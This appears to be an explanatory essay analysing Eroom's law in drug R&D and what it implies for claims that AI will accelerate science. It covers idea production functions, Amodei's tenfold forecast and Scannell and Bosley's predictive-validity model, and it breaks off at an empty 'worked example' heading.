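# Eroom's law as evidence on whether AI can speed up science

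## Eroom's law and the two conclusions drawn from it

Eroom's law is the observation that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research and development (R&D), adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Jack Scannell, an equity analyst who followed drug companies, described the pattern with three colleagues in 2012, in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, because new drugs kept getting more expensive while computing kept getting cheaper under Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip.

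Eroom's law often comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. If AI comes to do much of scientists' work, its benefits will depend heavily on whether more scientific work produces more useful results. Drug research is a well-measured case where it seems not to have. Sceptics therefore cite the law as a warning. Others, including OpenAI in *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), cite it as a failure that AI can repair.

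The measure is the number of new drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, divided by the drug and biotechnology industries' total R&D spending in constant dollars, including spending on drugs that fail. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, estimates that this ratio has fallen roughly a hundredfold, while OpenAI gives 80-fold. The difference is mostly rounding. Over 60 years, a ratio that halves every nine years falls by a factor of 2^(60/9), or about 100, and one that halves every nine and a half years falls by a factor of about 80.

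Munos (2009) examined the roughly 1,200 new drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950 and found that the industry's yearly output, the top of the ratio, had stayed essentially constant. The ratio fell because drug companies spent vastly more to discover about the same number of drugs.

The ratio also counts every approval equally, which is its main weakness. A vaccine for billions of people counts the same as a marginal cancer drug. Scannell concedes this, and adds that an approval today differs from one in the 1960s. He would rather count the years of healthy life that patients gain, but nobody can measure those with any precision.

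### From an idea to an approved drug

A drug usually starts as a guess about a disease, for instance that blocking one protein (the "target") would help. Chemists screen large libraries of compounds for ones that bind to the target, then improve the best of them by repeatedly designing, making and testing variants. Researchers test the surviving compounds in cell cultures and animals, which stand in for patients, before giving them to people. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose, Phase 2 trials look for the first signs of benefit, and Phase 3 trials test for benefit in large groups. The company then submits its results to the FDA. OpenAI puts the whole process at 12 to 15 years, of which trials take a median of 8.3. The FDA's review takes about ten months, down from more than two years in 1992.

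Most drug candidates drop out during development, which the industry calls attrition. OpenAI cites 7.9% as the share of drugs entering Phase 1 that reach the market, and a 2026 review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, puts it at about 10%. Scannell told Pablo Lubroth in a 2026 interview, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that nearly all the failed drugs had presumably worked well in earlier tests in mice and cell lines.

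The same 2026 review attributes about 75% of the cost of a new drug to candidates that failed. If companies could raise the success rate from 8% to 16% and the average failure still cost the same, the cost per approved drug would fall by about two fifths, even if no single step became cheaper or faster.

### Better tools, fewer drugs per dollar

Eroom's law is strange because the tools improved so much over the same period. OpenAI lists an 800-fold improvement in combinatorial chemistry (making many related compounds at once) and a billion-fold improvement in DNA sequencing. Scannell adds X-ray crystallography, which reveals the shapes of proteins, high-throughput screening, and computer-aided drug design. Companies widely adopted all of these. If drug discovery were limited by how quickly researchers could read genes or test compounds, drugs should have become much cheaper.

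Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes for why they did not, and gave them memorable names:

- "Better than the Beatles": each new drug has to beat an ever-growing back catalogue of good, cheap generics, which pushes research towards the diseases that have resisted treatment.
- The "cautious regulator": each drug scandal since thalidomide has tightened safety requirements that rarely loosen again.
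- "Throw money at it": companies answered problems by adding staff and budget, because returns had historically been good.
- The "basic research–brute force bias": the industry overrated how much molecular biology and mass screening raise a drug's chances of working in people.

In 2026 Scannell told Lubroth that the four explanations were still broadly correct for the period up to 2010. He said he would rename the second, because regulators reflect what society expects of them, and he thought the third had probably weakened as returns fell.

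Only the fourth cause is about research methods. The first is that past successes make it harder for new drugs to compete. A new blood pressure drug, for example, has to compete with decades of earlier ones that now cost very little, and this would be true however good the laboratories were. Some of the hundredfold fall therefore comes from markets, rules and budgets, and nobody has shown how much each cause contributed.

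### Whether the decline has stopped

Recent sources disagree about whether the law still holds. Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since about 2010. But a biotech investor writes in The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, also from 2026, that the law has "steadily continued", and credits Scannell with showing this. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a review from the same year, and OpenAI both repeat the nine-year doubling of costs without mentioning a break in the trend.

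Drug approvals ran at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, according to Scannell, and have roughly doubled since. Charles River, a contract research company, lists 20 for 2005 and 46 for 2025. If the number of drugs approved per real dollar had kept halving every nine years from 2010 to 2025, it would have fallen by a factor of 3.2. With approvals doubling, a rough calculation shows that real spending would have had to grow more than sixfold in those fifteen years, or about 13% a year.

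Spending grew much more slowly than that. The IQVIA Institute (2024), the research arm of a health-data company, reports that large drug companies spent $87 billion on R&D in 2014 and $163 billion in 2023, which is growth of about 7% a year before inflation. The accountancy firm Deloitte reports in *Be brave, be bold* (2025) that spending by its own group of large companies grew 7.69% a year from 2013 to 2020 and 6.44% a year since. Inflation accounts for two or three percentage points of that growth, so real spending roughly doubles over fifteen years. Approvals also doubled, so the ratio of approvals to real spending stayed about level.

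This calculation is too crude to distinguish a slight rise from a slight fall. Both spending series leave out small biotech firms, whose budgets may have grown faster, and neither reaches back to 2010. But the old rate of decline could have continued only if the series missed a huge amount of spending, so Scannell's "flat" fits the numbers far better than "steadily continued". In *Talking About Eroom's Law*, the blogger tlint101 did a similar calculation with trade-association figures and got about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars for 2012–2015, with a small upward curve afterwards.

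Part of the confusion comes from people using a different measure. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* tracks what large companies spend to bring one late-stage drug from discovery to launch. That cost rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. This 2.2-fold rise is well short of the 3.2-fold rise that doubling every nine years would give, and some of it is ordinary inflation, though Deloitte says most of it is not. Financial returns are different again because they also depend on prices and sales. By Deloitte's estimate, the average return on its companies' late-stage drugs fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%.

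Most of the hundredfold loss in efficiency has not been recovered. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials between 2012 and 2023, and found that efficiency had stabilised without a sustained turnaround and that late-stage failures were still a particular problem.

The plateau is also a little less impressive than it looks, because a simple count of approvals ignores how many patients each drug could treat. Scannell notes that the extra approvals came with fewer eligible patients per drug, partly because companies turned towards rare diseases. But he also sees a real improvement. Modern genetics lets researchers match a disease mechanism to the patients who have it, and for rare diseases with a simple genetic basis they can build laboratory models that predict human results fairly well. *The endless frontier?*,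 a 2020 paper on the same upturn, likewise notes that cancer researchers use biological markers to aim treatments at the right patients. If this reading is correct, the long decline stopped partly because researchers got better at choosing drugs for some diseases, not just because they tested more of them.

### The sceptics' argument

The sceptical case takes the long decline as its evidence. Spelled out, it goes like this:

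1. From 1950 to 2010, the tools of drug research became enormously faster and cheaper.
2. Over the same period, approved drugs per real dollar fell about a hundredfold.
3. So more research capacity does not bring more drugs per dollar.
4. AI is more research capacity.
5. So AI will not bring more drugs per dollar.

Scannell's favourite joke condenses the argument that faster computers have not made drugs cheaper to discover. According to The Century of Biology, when somebody posts that AI is about to revolutionise the drug industry, he replies that he now understands why a drug costs a hundred times more to discover than in 1950: "Our computers have slowed down."

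It is a good joke, but the step from the first two lines to the third is shaky, because nobody knows what would have happened without the better tools. If generics, regulation and growing budgets were all pushing costs up at once, the tools may have helped a lot without offsetting the increase. They may also have needed time. Scannell himself retold to Lubroth an analogy from David Shaywitz about American factories, which at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity barely moved. The large gains came over the following 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories around electricity.

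Line 4 contains the hidden premise that AI is the *same kind* of capacity as the earlier tools. Judging whether it is requires distinguishing two ways of improving research, which are raising throughput and raising predictive validity. Throughput is the number of candidates, hypotheses or experiments that researchers can handle in a given time or for a given cost. A robot that tests ten thousand compounds a day instead of ten has higher throughput. Predictive validity is how closely the scores that a test or model gives to candidates correlate with their usefulness in patients. Scannell explains that a model has high predictive validity if it ranks candidates in the same order that researchers would find by trying them all in people. Animal models of bacterial infection did this well and led to drugs that worked, but researchers widely accept that the available models of advanced Alzheimer's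 disease do it badly.

If a test's scores have no correlation with what happens in patients, the top scorer out of a million compounds is no more likely to work than one picked at random, and screening faster doesn't help. Most real tests fall somewhere between that and perfection, so screening faster helps by an amount that depends on how good the test is.

So the sceptical argument works if AI mainly adds throughput, as many of the older tools did. It fails to the extent that AI improves the choice among candidates. Scannell's considered view is closer to this than his joke suggests. He told Lubroth that many AI tools are "incredibly useful" and that good models combined with high throughput would be very powerful. His complaint is about firms that choose a biological model because it is easy to automate, and so produce more wrong answers per second. He also puts the burden of proof on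 the optimists, who in his view need to explain why AI should raise overall productivity when gene sequencing and other huge advances did not. (Scannell has a professional stake in this. He used to run a consultancy on the quality of disease models, and he now runs a biotech company.)

The same reasoning appears in a larger dispute about takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far greater capability and effect on the world. The argument is that if vastly better tools could not stop drugs from getting more expensive to develop, then large numbers of AIs doing research might not do much for other sciences, or for AI research itself. Here the hidden premise is much further from the evidence, because it must also hold in fields without patients or clinical trials.

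### The optimists' argument

Optimists accept the same history and blame it on something that AI could fix:

1. Drugs per dollar fell even though the tools improved.
2. So what researchers lacked was understanding of disease, and good decisions based on it.
3. AI can supply both.
4. So AI can reverse the fall.

In OpenAI's version, scientists have to train for longer and specialise more narrowly as knowledge piles up, until people in neighbouring fields can no longer judge each other's work. The philosopher Elijah Millgram calls this condition the Great Endarkenment. An AI system trained across many fields could translate between them. OpenAI's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A drug team that once waited months for a specialist to work out a protein's structure can now have a prediction in minutes.

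OpenAI takes its headline number from the 2012 paper by Scannell and his colleagues, but overspecialisation is not among the four causes they give. A geneticist who understood chemistry perfectly would still have to develop drugs that improve on cheap generics. The overspecialisation diagnosis also suits OpenAI commercially, because the company sells a system for reading and summarising. About three quarters of the life-science users that OpenAI identified use ChatGPT to work with scientific literature.

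This argument tacitly assumes that the missing understanding already exists, scattered across papers and databases, and that a good enough reader could put it together. That is plausible for some problems, but for others the missing fact is what a certain drug does in a certain kind of patient, which no paper reports because nobody has tried it. Scannell told Lubroth that computation in biology is often limited by data rather than algorithms, and that producing new data is often slow. In his OECD essay, Scannell argues that laboratory models that are poor at identifying good drugs are unlikely to produce the reliable data needed to train an AI to identify them.

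OpenAI partly agrees. It places the bottleneck in clinical trials, where time, cost and failure are concentrated, and warns that gains from AI will stall if the United States lacks the physical capacity to test what the models generate. A second group of optimists does not need the premise. They grant that research keeps getting harder but argue that AI labour will grow faster than the difficulty does.

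## Whether more research labour can outrun falling productivity

If the research needed to find a drug doubles every nine years but the supply of research labour doubles every year, the supply grows much faster than the need. The result then depends on how much output the extra labour produces, and growth economists have an equation for that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply the equation to AI. They ask how much research effort the world would need to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Research effort here means human or AI research labour, adjusted for quality. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times more efficient each year and the computing power available for running models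 grows 2.5-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a more cautious estimate of tenfold a year for effective computing power as a whole, and leaves open how much of it turns into new abilities. Both rates are far higher than 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse start counting when AI contributes as much research effort as all human scientists, because from then on the total grows at roughly the same rate as AI research effort.

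### The idea production function

The equation is called an idea production function. It gives the growth rate of technology:

Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Ȧ is the speed at which A is rising, so Ȧ/A is its growth rate.
- S is research effort.
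- α is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ is how strongly growth responds to more research effort at one time.
- β is how quickly research gets harder as technology advances.

If λ were 1 and β were 0, doubling the number of researchers would always double growth. In practice, returns diminish in two ways.

Ideas get harder to find, probably because researchers take the easy ones first. Economists call this "fishing out" and measure it with the parameter β. When β is 2.4, a doubling of technology cuts the growth rate produced by the same research effort to about a fifth of what it was.

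Researchers also duplicate one another's work, an effect known as "stepping on toes", which λ measures. If λ is 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may be too pessimistic for AI. They cite work by the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to a fall in average ability as more people go into research. This fall wouldn't happen with copies of an AI, which are all equally able. But copies of one model may approach problems in similar ways, and so could duplicate each other's work more than people do.

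### A century in a decade

Suppose research effort grows 4% a year, as it has for most of the past century. If the growth rate of technology is steady, it must equal λ times the growth of effort, divided by β. That is 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century of progress in a decade means going ten times as fast for ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the effort required like this:

1. To make technology grow ten times as fast at once, effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
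2. Research now gets harder ten times as fast too, so effort has to grow 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years this is a factor of 1.4^10, or about 29.
3. Multiplying the two gives roughly 620.

Nobody could multiply the world's research 21-fold overnight. If effort grows steadily instead, they find that it has to about double every year, or grow roughly 1,000-fold over the decade. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows much faster than that, increasing fivefold a year after AI matches human scientists, or about ten million-fold in ten years. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress.

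The value of λ is uncertain, but it doesn't matter much here. If β is adjusted each time to fit the same history, the same three steps give about 290 instead of 620 when λ is 1, and about 2,900 when it is 0.5, both far below ten million.

So far the calculation treats research as pure thinking. Laboratories, equipment and hands matter too, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also try splitting research effort into cognitive labour C and physical inputs P:

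S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

They take the 70% from labour's share of R&D spending. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the initial jump in cognitive labour has to be about 80-fold, 3.73 times the earlier figure. Cognitive labour then has to grow 43% faster, or about 57% a year instead of 40%. The total increase over the decade is a little over 7,000-fold, and they allow for 10,000-fold.

The formula only partly allows for the physical side of research, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With the laboratories frozen, going ten times as fast takes 80 times the thinking and going a hundred times as fast takes 6,400 times, but no speed is out of reach. If every new drug instead needs a certain amount of laboratory work that better thinking can't reduce, extra thinking adds nothing once the laboratories are full. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect drug development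 to speed up less than fields like mathematics, and their figure of a century's progress in a decade is an average over all technology.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a more serious warning in a footnote, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Suppose technology's growth rate rises with the logarithm of research effort instead of a power of it. This version can easily be set to match the original formula today, with 1% more effort bringing 0.75% more growth. But ten million times the effort then makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. In the original formula, the same increase would at first make it grow about 180,000 times as fast. They concede that with the logarithm "the case no longer seems clear".

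We can't tell from history which version is right, because research effort has never grown by nearly that much. The equation has been fitted to an increase of about 23-fold since the 1930s.

### What the record shows for medicine

That 23-fold figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the best-known evidence that research is getting less productive. They measure research productivity by dividing the growth that research produced by the "effective number of researchers", which is R&D spending divided by the average pay of American men with a university degree. Researchers' pay rises as a country gets richer, so if they had corrected spending only for inflation, research would look less productive even if every scientist kept finding as many ideas as before.

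For the US economy as a whole, Bloom et al. (2020) found that research productivity fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s to the early 2000s. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the company-level analysis for China and Germany and found a decline there too.

Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β range from 0.2 for computer chips to as much as 7.2 for corn yields, with 3.4 for the whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a later estimate of 3.1 for the economy, which falls to 2.4 after allowing for duplication. There is no estimate for medicine, because β only makes sense for things that grow by a percentage each year, and neither new drugs nor years of life do. The 2.4 could therefore be much too high or much too low for drug research.

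For drugs, Bloom and colleagues count FDA approvals and compare them with R&D spending by members of the US industry's trade association. For three categories of disease, they measure output as the years of life that patients gained as death rates fell, and input as the number of scientific publications about the disease, or only those that report clinical trials.

| What they measured | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
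|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 (11 by 2007) |
| All cancers, publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| All cancers, trials | 1975–2006 | 14.1 | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer, publications | 1975–2006 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Breast cancer, trials | 1975–2006 | 16.3 | 22.6 |
| Heart disease, publications | 1968–2011 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Heart disease, trials | 1968–2011 | 24.2 | 25.3 |

The figures for new drugs agree fairly well with Eroom's law. An 11-fold fall in 37 years means halving about every eleven years, a bit slower than the nine years for drugs per dollar. The spending data differ, but some of the gap is probably due to scientists' pay rising faster than inflation. For this reason, Bloom and colleagues stress in their *Online Appendix* (2019) that their measure is not drugs per dollar. The partial recovery after 2007 also fits the plateau in Eroom's law.

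The disease figures are less reliable. For cancer, productivity either barely fell or fell almost fivefold, depending on which publications one counts. The number of published trials is also an imperfect measure of research effort, because it depends on how much scientists publish. And much of the fall in heart disease deaths came from fewer people getting the disease. Still, research on both cancer categories became more productive until the mid-1980s and only then less so, which suggests that research in a field can get easier for a while.

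Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. The question is fair for chips or the economy, where each new percentage point is a bigger absolute improvement than the last. It doesn't affect the drug figures, which are plain counts.

The bigger problem is that we can't tell from these numbers why productivity fell. If output stays flat while effort rises ninefold, measured productivity falls to a ninth, whatever the reason. Good ideas may have run out, or companies may have wasted the extra money. Bloom and colleagues mention that firms might be doing "defensive" research to protect their existing products, and cite the economists Akcigit and Liu, who suggest that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends.

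### Why the cause of the decline matters

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on why productivity is falling. Suppose the world wants ten times as many approved drugs each year for ten years, and Eroom's law holds throughout. How much would annual spending have to rise by the end of the decade?

If productivity falls with calendar time, it falls by a factor of 2^(10/9), or about 2.2, over ten years. Spending then has to rise about 22-fold (10 × 2.2).

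If productivity instead falls with the number of drugs already found, companies working at ten times the old rate go through a century's worth of decline in the decade. Productivity falls by a factor of 2^(100/9), or about 2,200, so spending has to rise about 22,000-fold to sustain the tenfold rate.

Large drug companies spent $163 billion on R&D in 2023, according to the IQVIA Institute. Multiplying that by 22 gives about $3.6 trillion a year, and multiplying it by 22,000 gives $3.6 quadrillion, roughly thirty times the world economy's annual output.

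The record up to 2010 fits both versions equally well. Munos found that the industry produced about the same number of drugs every year, so the cumulative number of drugs rose steadily with time, and the trend alone cannot separate the effect of one from the other.

Scannell's four causes also differ in what they imply. Tightening regulation depends more on calendar time. The growing back catalogue of cheap generics depends on how many good drugs already exist, so a large number of AI-discovered drugs would add to the competition that later drugs face. If the main cause was companies throwing money at the problem, neither calculation is right, because much of the spending bought nothing and a better-run industry could get more drugs without anything close to a 22-fold increase.

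Since 2010, approvals have roughly doubled and drugs per dollar have stayed about level. If each new drug made the next one harder to find at the old rate, drugs per dollar should have fallen five- to tenfold by 2025. If only time mattered, they should have fallen about threefold. This partial test counts against both versions, but more heavily against the first, which has the 22,000 figure. Drugs per dollar probably held steady because genetics opened up diseases that earlier researchers couldn't do much about, which means the stock of findable drugs isn't fixed. Scannell's point about fewer eligible patients per drug still applies, so some of the new stock may be less valuable than the old.

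### Averages, margins and dollars

Eroom's law also measures an average, the total number of new drugs divided by total R&D spending. But the value of AI labour depends on the marginal return, which is how much one more researcher would add.

If a company spends $10 billion testing ten drugs and one works, it averages one drug per $10 billion. A scientist hired to raise throughput, who then came up with an eleventh candidate, would add nothing because there would be no money left to test it. A scientist who improved the choice among candidates, by identifying five of the ten as failures before they were tested, would have saved the company $5 billion. The average before the hire is equally poor in both cases, so it can't be used to estimate the value of either scientist.

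Scannell also warns that averages can mislead, because most new drugs help patients only a little and earn little money. Bloom and colleagues note that only two or three of each year's new drugs succeed commercially. An AI that added two more such drugs a year would hardly change the number of approvals per dollar, but it could roughly double the number of important drugs.

Research spending also differs from research labour, because budgets pay for equipment, materials and trials as well as staff. This difference supports the optimists' case in some ways and weakens it in others.

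AI could make research effort so cheap that drugs per dollar go up even if research keeps getting harder in the way Bloom and colleagues describe. For example, if each new drug took a thousand times more thinking than the last, but the price of thinking had fallen ten-thousandfold, the thinking would cost a tenth as much as before.

But making thinking cheap only saves money that was spent on thinking. Suppose labour makes up 70% of the cost of a drug, as it does for R&D generally, and AI makes all of it free. If everything else costs the same per drug, the total falls to 30% of what it was, and drugs per dollar rise 3.3-fold. That would undo less than 16 of the 60 years of Eroom's law. To do much better, AI would also have to reduce the other work each successful drug requires, for example by avoiding failures.

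### Amodei's tenfold forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks more research labour would outrun falling productivity. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, and his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains probably the most influential forecast on this subject. As quoted in the October 2024 blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, he predicts that AI will compress the progress human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10, about a tenfold acceleration.

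Amodei's forecast is conditional on "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He pictures it working as a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments as well as analysing data. So if a present-day tool failed to speed up drug discovery, that wouldn't refute his forecast.

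Economists study the marginal returns to factors of production such as labour, land and capital, meaning how much more output one extra unit would bring. Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, given everything else that a task requires. A brilliant scientist still has to wait for cells to grow, obtain data and follow the law. Amodei expects such constraints to hold AI back heavily at first, and expects AI to find ways around many of them later, including slow trials and poor experimental models. He rejects both the view that these constraints would leave better-than-human intelligence with very little to add and the view that intelligence would overcome them at once.

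This framework is more useful than a single equation for all of technology because it lets the answer differ from task to task. But it doesn't produce a number, so for the tenfold figure Amodei relies on a claim about the history of biology.

He thinks a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, "arguably" drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are broadly useful tools for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests to him that they depend on skill rather than random search. If so, a large supply of very skilled AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a page of notes on the essay, calls the point about repeat discoverers "powerfully compelling".

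Pure luck is unlikely to explain why some biologists make more than one major discovery. If a hundred major discoveries had fallen at random among 100,000 equally placed biologists, there would be only about a 5% chance of anyone making two. But biologists are not equally placed. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better equipment and the pick of the best students, all of which make another discovery more likely. AI could supply the talent, but somebody would still have to provide the money, equipment and students.

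The history of particular tools supports Amodei better. In the 1980s, biologists first noticed the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR gene editing, but nobody turned them into a general editing tool until 2012. Some of that time was spent working out the biology, but many more very capable people working on the problem would plausibly have developed the tool sooner.

The step from more discoveries to ten times the progress is weaker. Suppose that tool discoveries account for half of all progress, and AI makes them ten times as frequent without speeding up the other half. Progress would then be 5.5 times as fast. The speedup may be smaller still, because discoveries take time to turn into treatments. If half the time from idea to treatment is spent on follow-up work that AI can't shorten, the whole process becomes less than twice as fast. Amodei would answer that his virtual biologists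 do the follow-up work as well. That may be right, but then the forecast depends on how much they can speed up ordinary laboratory and clinical work, and the history of great discoveries is no longer the main evidence for it.

Amodei puts limits on his own forecast. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the two speeds are about the same. He seems to doubt that AI can get started that quickly, presumably because experiments and everything built on them take a certain amount of time however many geniuses are available.

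Some of Amodei's readers think tenfold is too low, since AI systems would keep improving after they overtook the best human scientists. Amodei replies that smarter AI would face the same diminishing returns, and that factors other than intelligence would eventually determine the pace.

Eroom's law is the hardest test for Amodei's evidence. Between 1950 and 2010, biologists discovered many tools of the kind he has in mind, yet the number of new drugs approved each year hardly changed. The tools may have been slow to produce results, as electric motors were in factories, and the improvement since 2010, which is partly due to genetics, supports this explanation. But Amodei's forecast is about biology as a whole, which advanced enormously over those sixty years without producing more new drugs each year. The tenfold acceleration he forecasts could happen in the laboratory and still produce a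 much smaller gain for patients.

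## What more candidates are worth when the tests predict poorly

From the 1980s on, drug companies learned to make and test compounds far faster, yet for decades they launched about as many drugs a year as before. This is the closest thing we have to a historical experiment on raising throughput. Sceptics about AI rely on it heavily because AI could raise throughput again, and by more.

### The screening boom

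During the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry increased the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year by an estimated 800-fold, according to the 2012 paper that named Eroom's law. By the same paper's estimate, the cost of high-throughput screening, in which robots test a whole library of compounds against a protein, had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography took at least a thousand times fewer hours than it had 50 years earlier.

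These figures are rough. In his OECD essay, Scannell says only that such tools became "orders of magnitude" cheaper, while an article he co-wrote for Drug Target Review puts the gain in crystallography at ten-thousand-fold. The figures also measure different things. A chemist who makes 800 times as many molecules can't test them all unless testing gets cheaper too. The reported gain in testing is only tenfold, though this leaves out the earlier switch from people to robots.

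Companies also changed what they tested compounds on. By the 1980s and 1990s, Scannell told Lubroth, the industry had come to think of a drug target as a single protein produced by a gene. A company could isolate the protein, screen for the compounds that bound to it most tightly, and leave the more complicated biology for later. This approach was quick and well suited to robotic screening.

If all this had helped companies pick better candidates, a larger share of the drugs entering human trials should have passed, other things being equal. The share didn't rise. Lubroth, summarising the 2012 paper, writes that clinical success rates stayed flat for fifty years. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) says that drug candidates had become more likely to fail in trials than they were in the 1970s.

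Scannell contrasts the screening boom with the methods of James Black, the British pharmacologist behind the first beta blockers, in the 1960s, and the first drugs to reduce stomach acid by blocking the H2 receptor, in the 1970s. Scannell believes Black tested the beta blockers on a piece of beating guinea-pig heart. For the H2 drugs, Black's team did some of the work in living animals, where they could simultaneously measure acid production, side effects and how the body handled the compound. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but it was "remarkably informative".

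The early target-based teams usually improved a compound's potency first. They ended up with molecules that bound tightly to the protein but were bad in other ways that mattered, and by the time they learned this from a more realistic test, it was too late to fix. Black's team couldn't easily make that mistake, because a compound that looked good to them had already worked in a whole animal.

One brilliant pharmacologist's record doesn't prove much, though, because plenty of slow animal work from the same period presumably led nowhere and was forgotten. Antibiotics allow a fairer comparison.

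### A few hundred dyes against millions of compounds

Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up, compare two searches for antibacterial drugs about seventy years apart.

In the early 1930s, the German bacteriologist Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on bacterial cultures and infected mice. In 1932 he found one that protected the mice, whose bodies converted it into the active drug, but did nothing to bacteria in a dish. He would have rejected this dye if he had tested only on cultures. A close relative of it became Prontosil, the first sulfa drug.

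In the late 1990s and early 2000s, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 high-throughput screens for new antibacterials, each with up to 500,000 compounds. It got 16 hits (compounds with some activity) and five leads (hits worth improving), but no broad-spectrum drug worth putting into trials. Other companies did no better. Between them, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens against 60 targets without producing a credible candidate.

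The likely reason is that an isolated protein is a poor substitute for a bacterium. Bacteria have barriers that keep many compounds out and pumps that expel others, so a compound can bind perfectly to the protein in a test and never reach it in a patient. Some of the targets may also have been wrong, because bacteria don't always need the same genes in an animal as in a laboratory. Domagk's tests on infected mice could detect all of these problems.

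Scannell and colleagues consider two other explanations. The first is that the company libraries of the 1990s contained many compounds of a kind that rarely makes good antibacterials, but Domagk had only dyes to test. The second is that the modern companies were looking for drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which are harder to find, but the industry found plenty of those between the 1940s and the 1960s using tests similar to Domagk's.

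But if earlier researchers had already found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics, the ones left for GlaxoSmithKline to find may have been the difficult ones. The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets one famous success against a full count of failures, and we don't know how many small screens in the 1930s found nothing. Even so, running more than 125 screens without finding a credible candidate is a terrible result, and the explanation from bacterial biology fits it well.

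Success in animals doesn't guarantee success in patients either. By 2007, researchers had reported some benefit in animals from at least 883 drugs for strokes caused by a blocked artery. They had tried 97 of them in patients, and only two clearly worked. Researchers gave tirilazad, one of the failures, to animals a median of ten minutes after the stroke, but to patients a median of five hours after. Mice are a good test of drugs for bacterial infections, but they were a poor test of drugs for stroke, at least as researchers used them.

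### Scannell and Bosley's model

Scannell and Bosley asked how much a better test is worth compared with a faster one. In their model, every candidate has a test score, Y, and a true value in patients, R. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity.

The company takes a candidate forward if its score reaches a threshold y, and the candidate works if its true value reaches a second threshold r. Success is the share of the chosen candidates that work, known as the positive predictive value (PPV):

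PPV = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

Higher throughput lets a company set a stricter first threshold, because it has to test about a thousand candidates to find one in the top thousandth.

Over much of the range Scannell and colleagues examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved the PPV more than testing ten times as many candidates did, and in some cases more than testing a hundred times as many. When ρ is very low, testing more candidates barely improves the PPV. In one of their examples, one candidate in 1,000 is good enough to work and the company tests 10,000 for each one it takes forward. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the PPV, from 5% to 10%. To get the same improvement just by testing more candidates, the company would have to test about 40 times as many, or 400,000.

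The result depends on several assumptions:

- Good candidates are rare, at most about one in ten. The model therefore describes laboratory research better than late-stage trials.
- The extra candidates are as good on average as the earlier ones. A company that expands its library with junk gets less.
- The test stays equally accurate as it gets faster.
- The scores follow a bell curve. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often got similar results, but not always.

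The bell curve may overstate the value of screening more compounds, because it assumes that the highest scores are as trustworthy as the rest. In a real screen of ten million compounds, some will score near the top for misleading reasons, such as sticking to every protein they touch. A bigger screen will find more of these compounds.

Companies rarely rely on a single test, so Scannell and Bosley also model several in a row. In one comparison, finding one good candidate requires screening 14 with a single test whose correlation is 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, or 70 with three at 0.6. The single test still gives the highest PPV. Adding a test can even make the final choice worse if the new test mostly repeats the old one and poorly predicts results in patients.

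### A worked example

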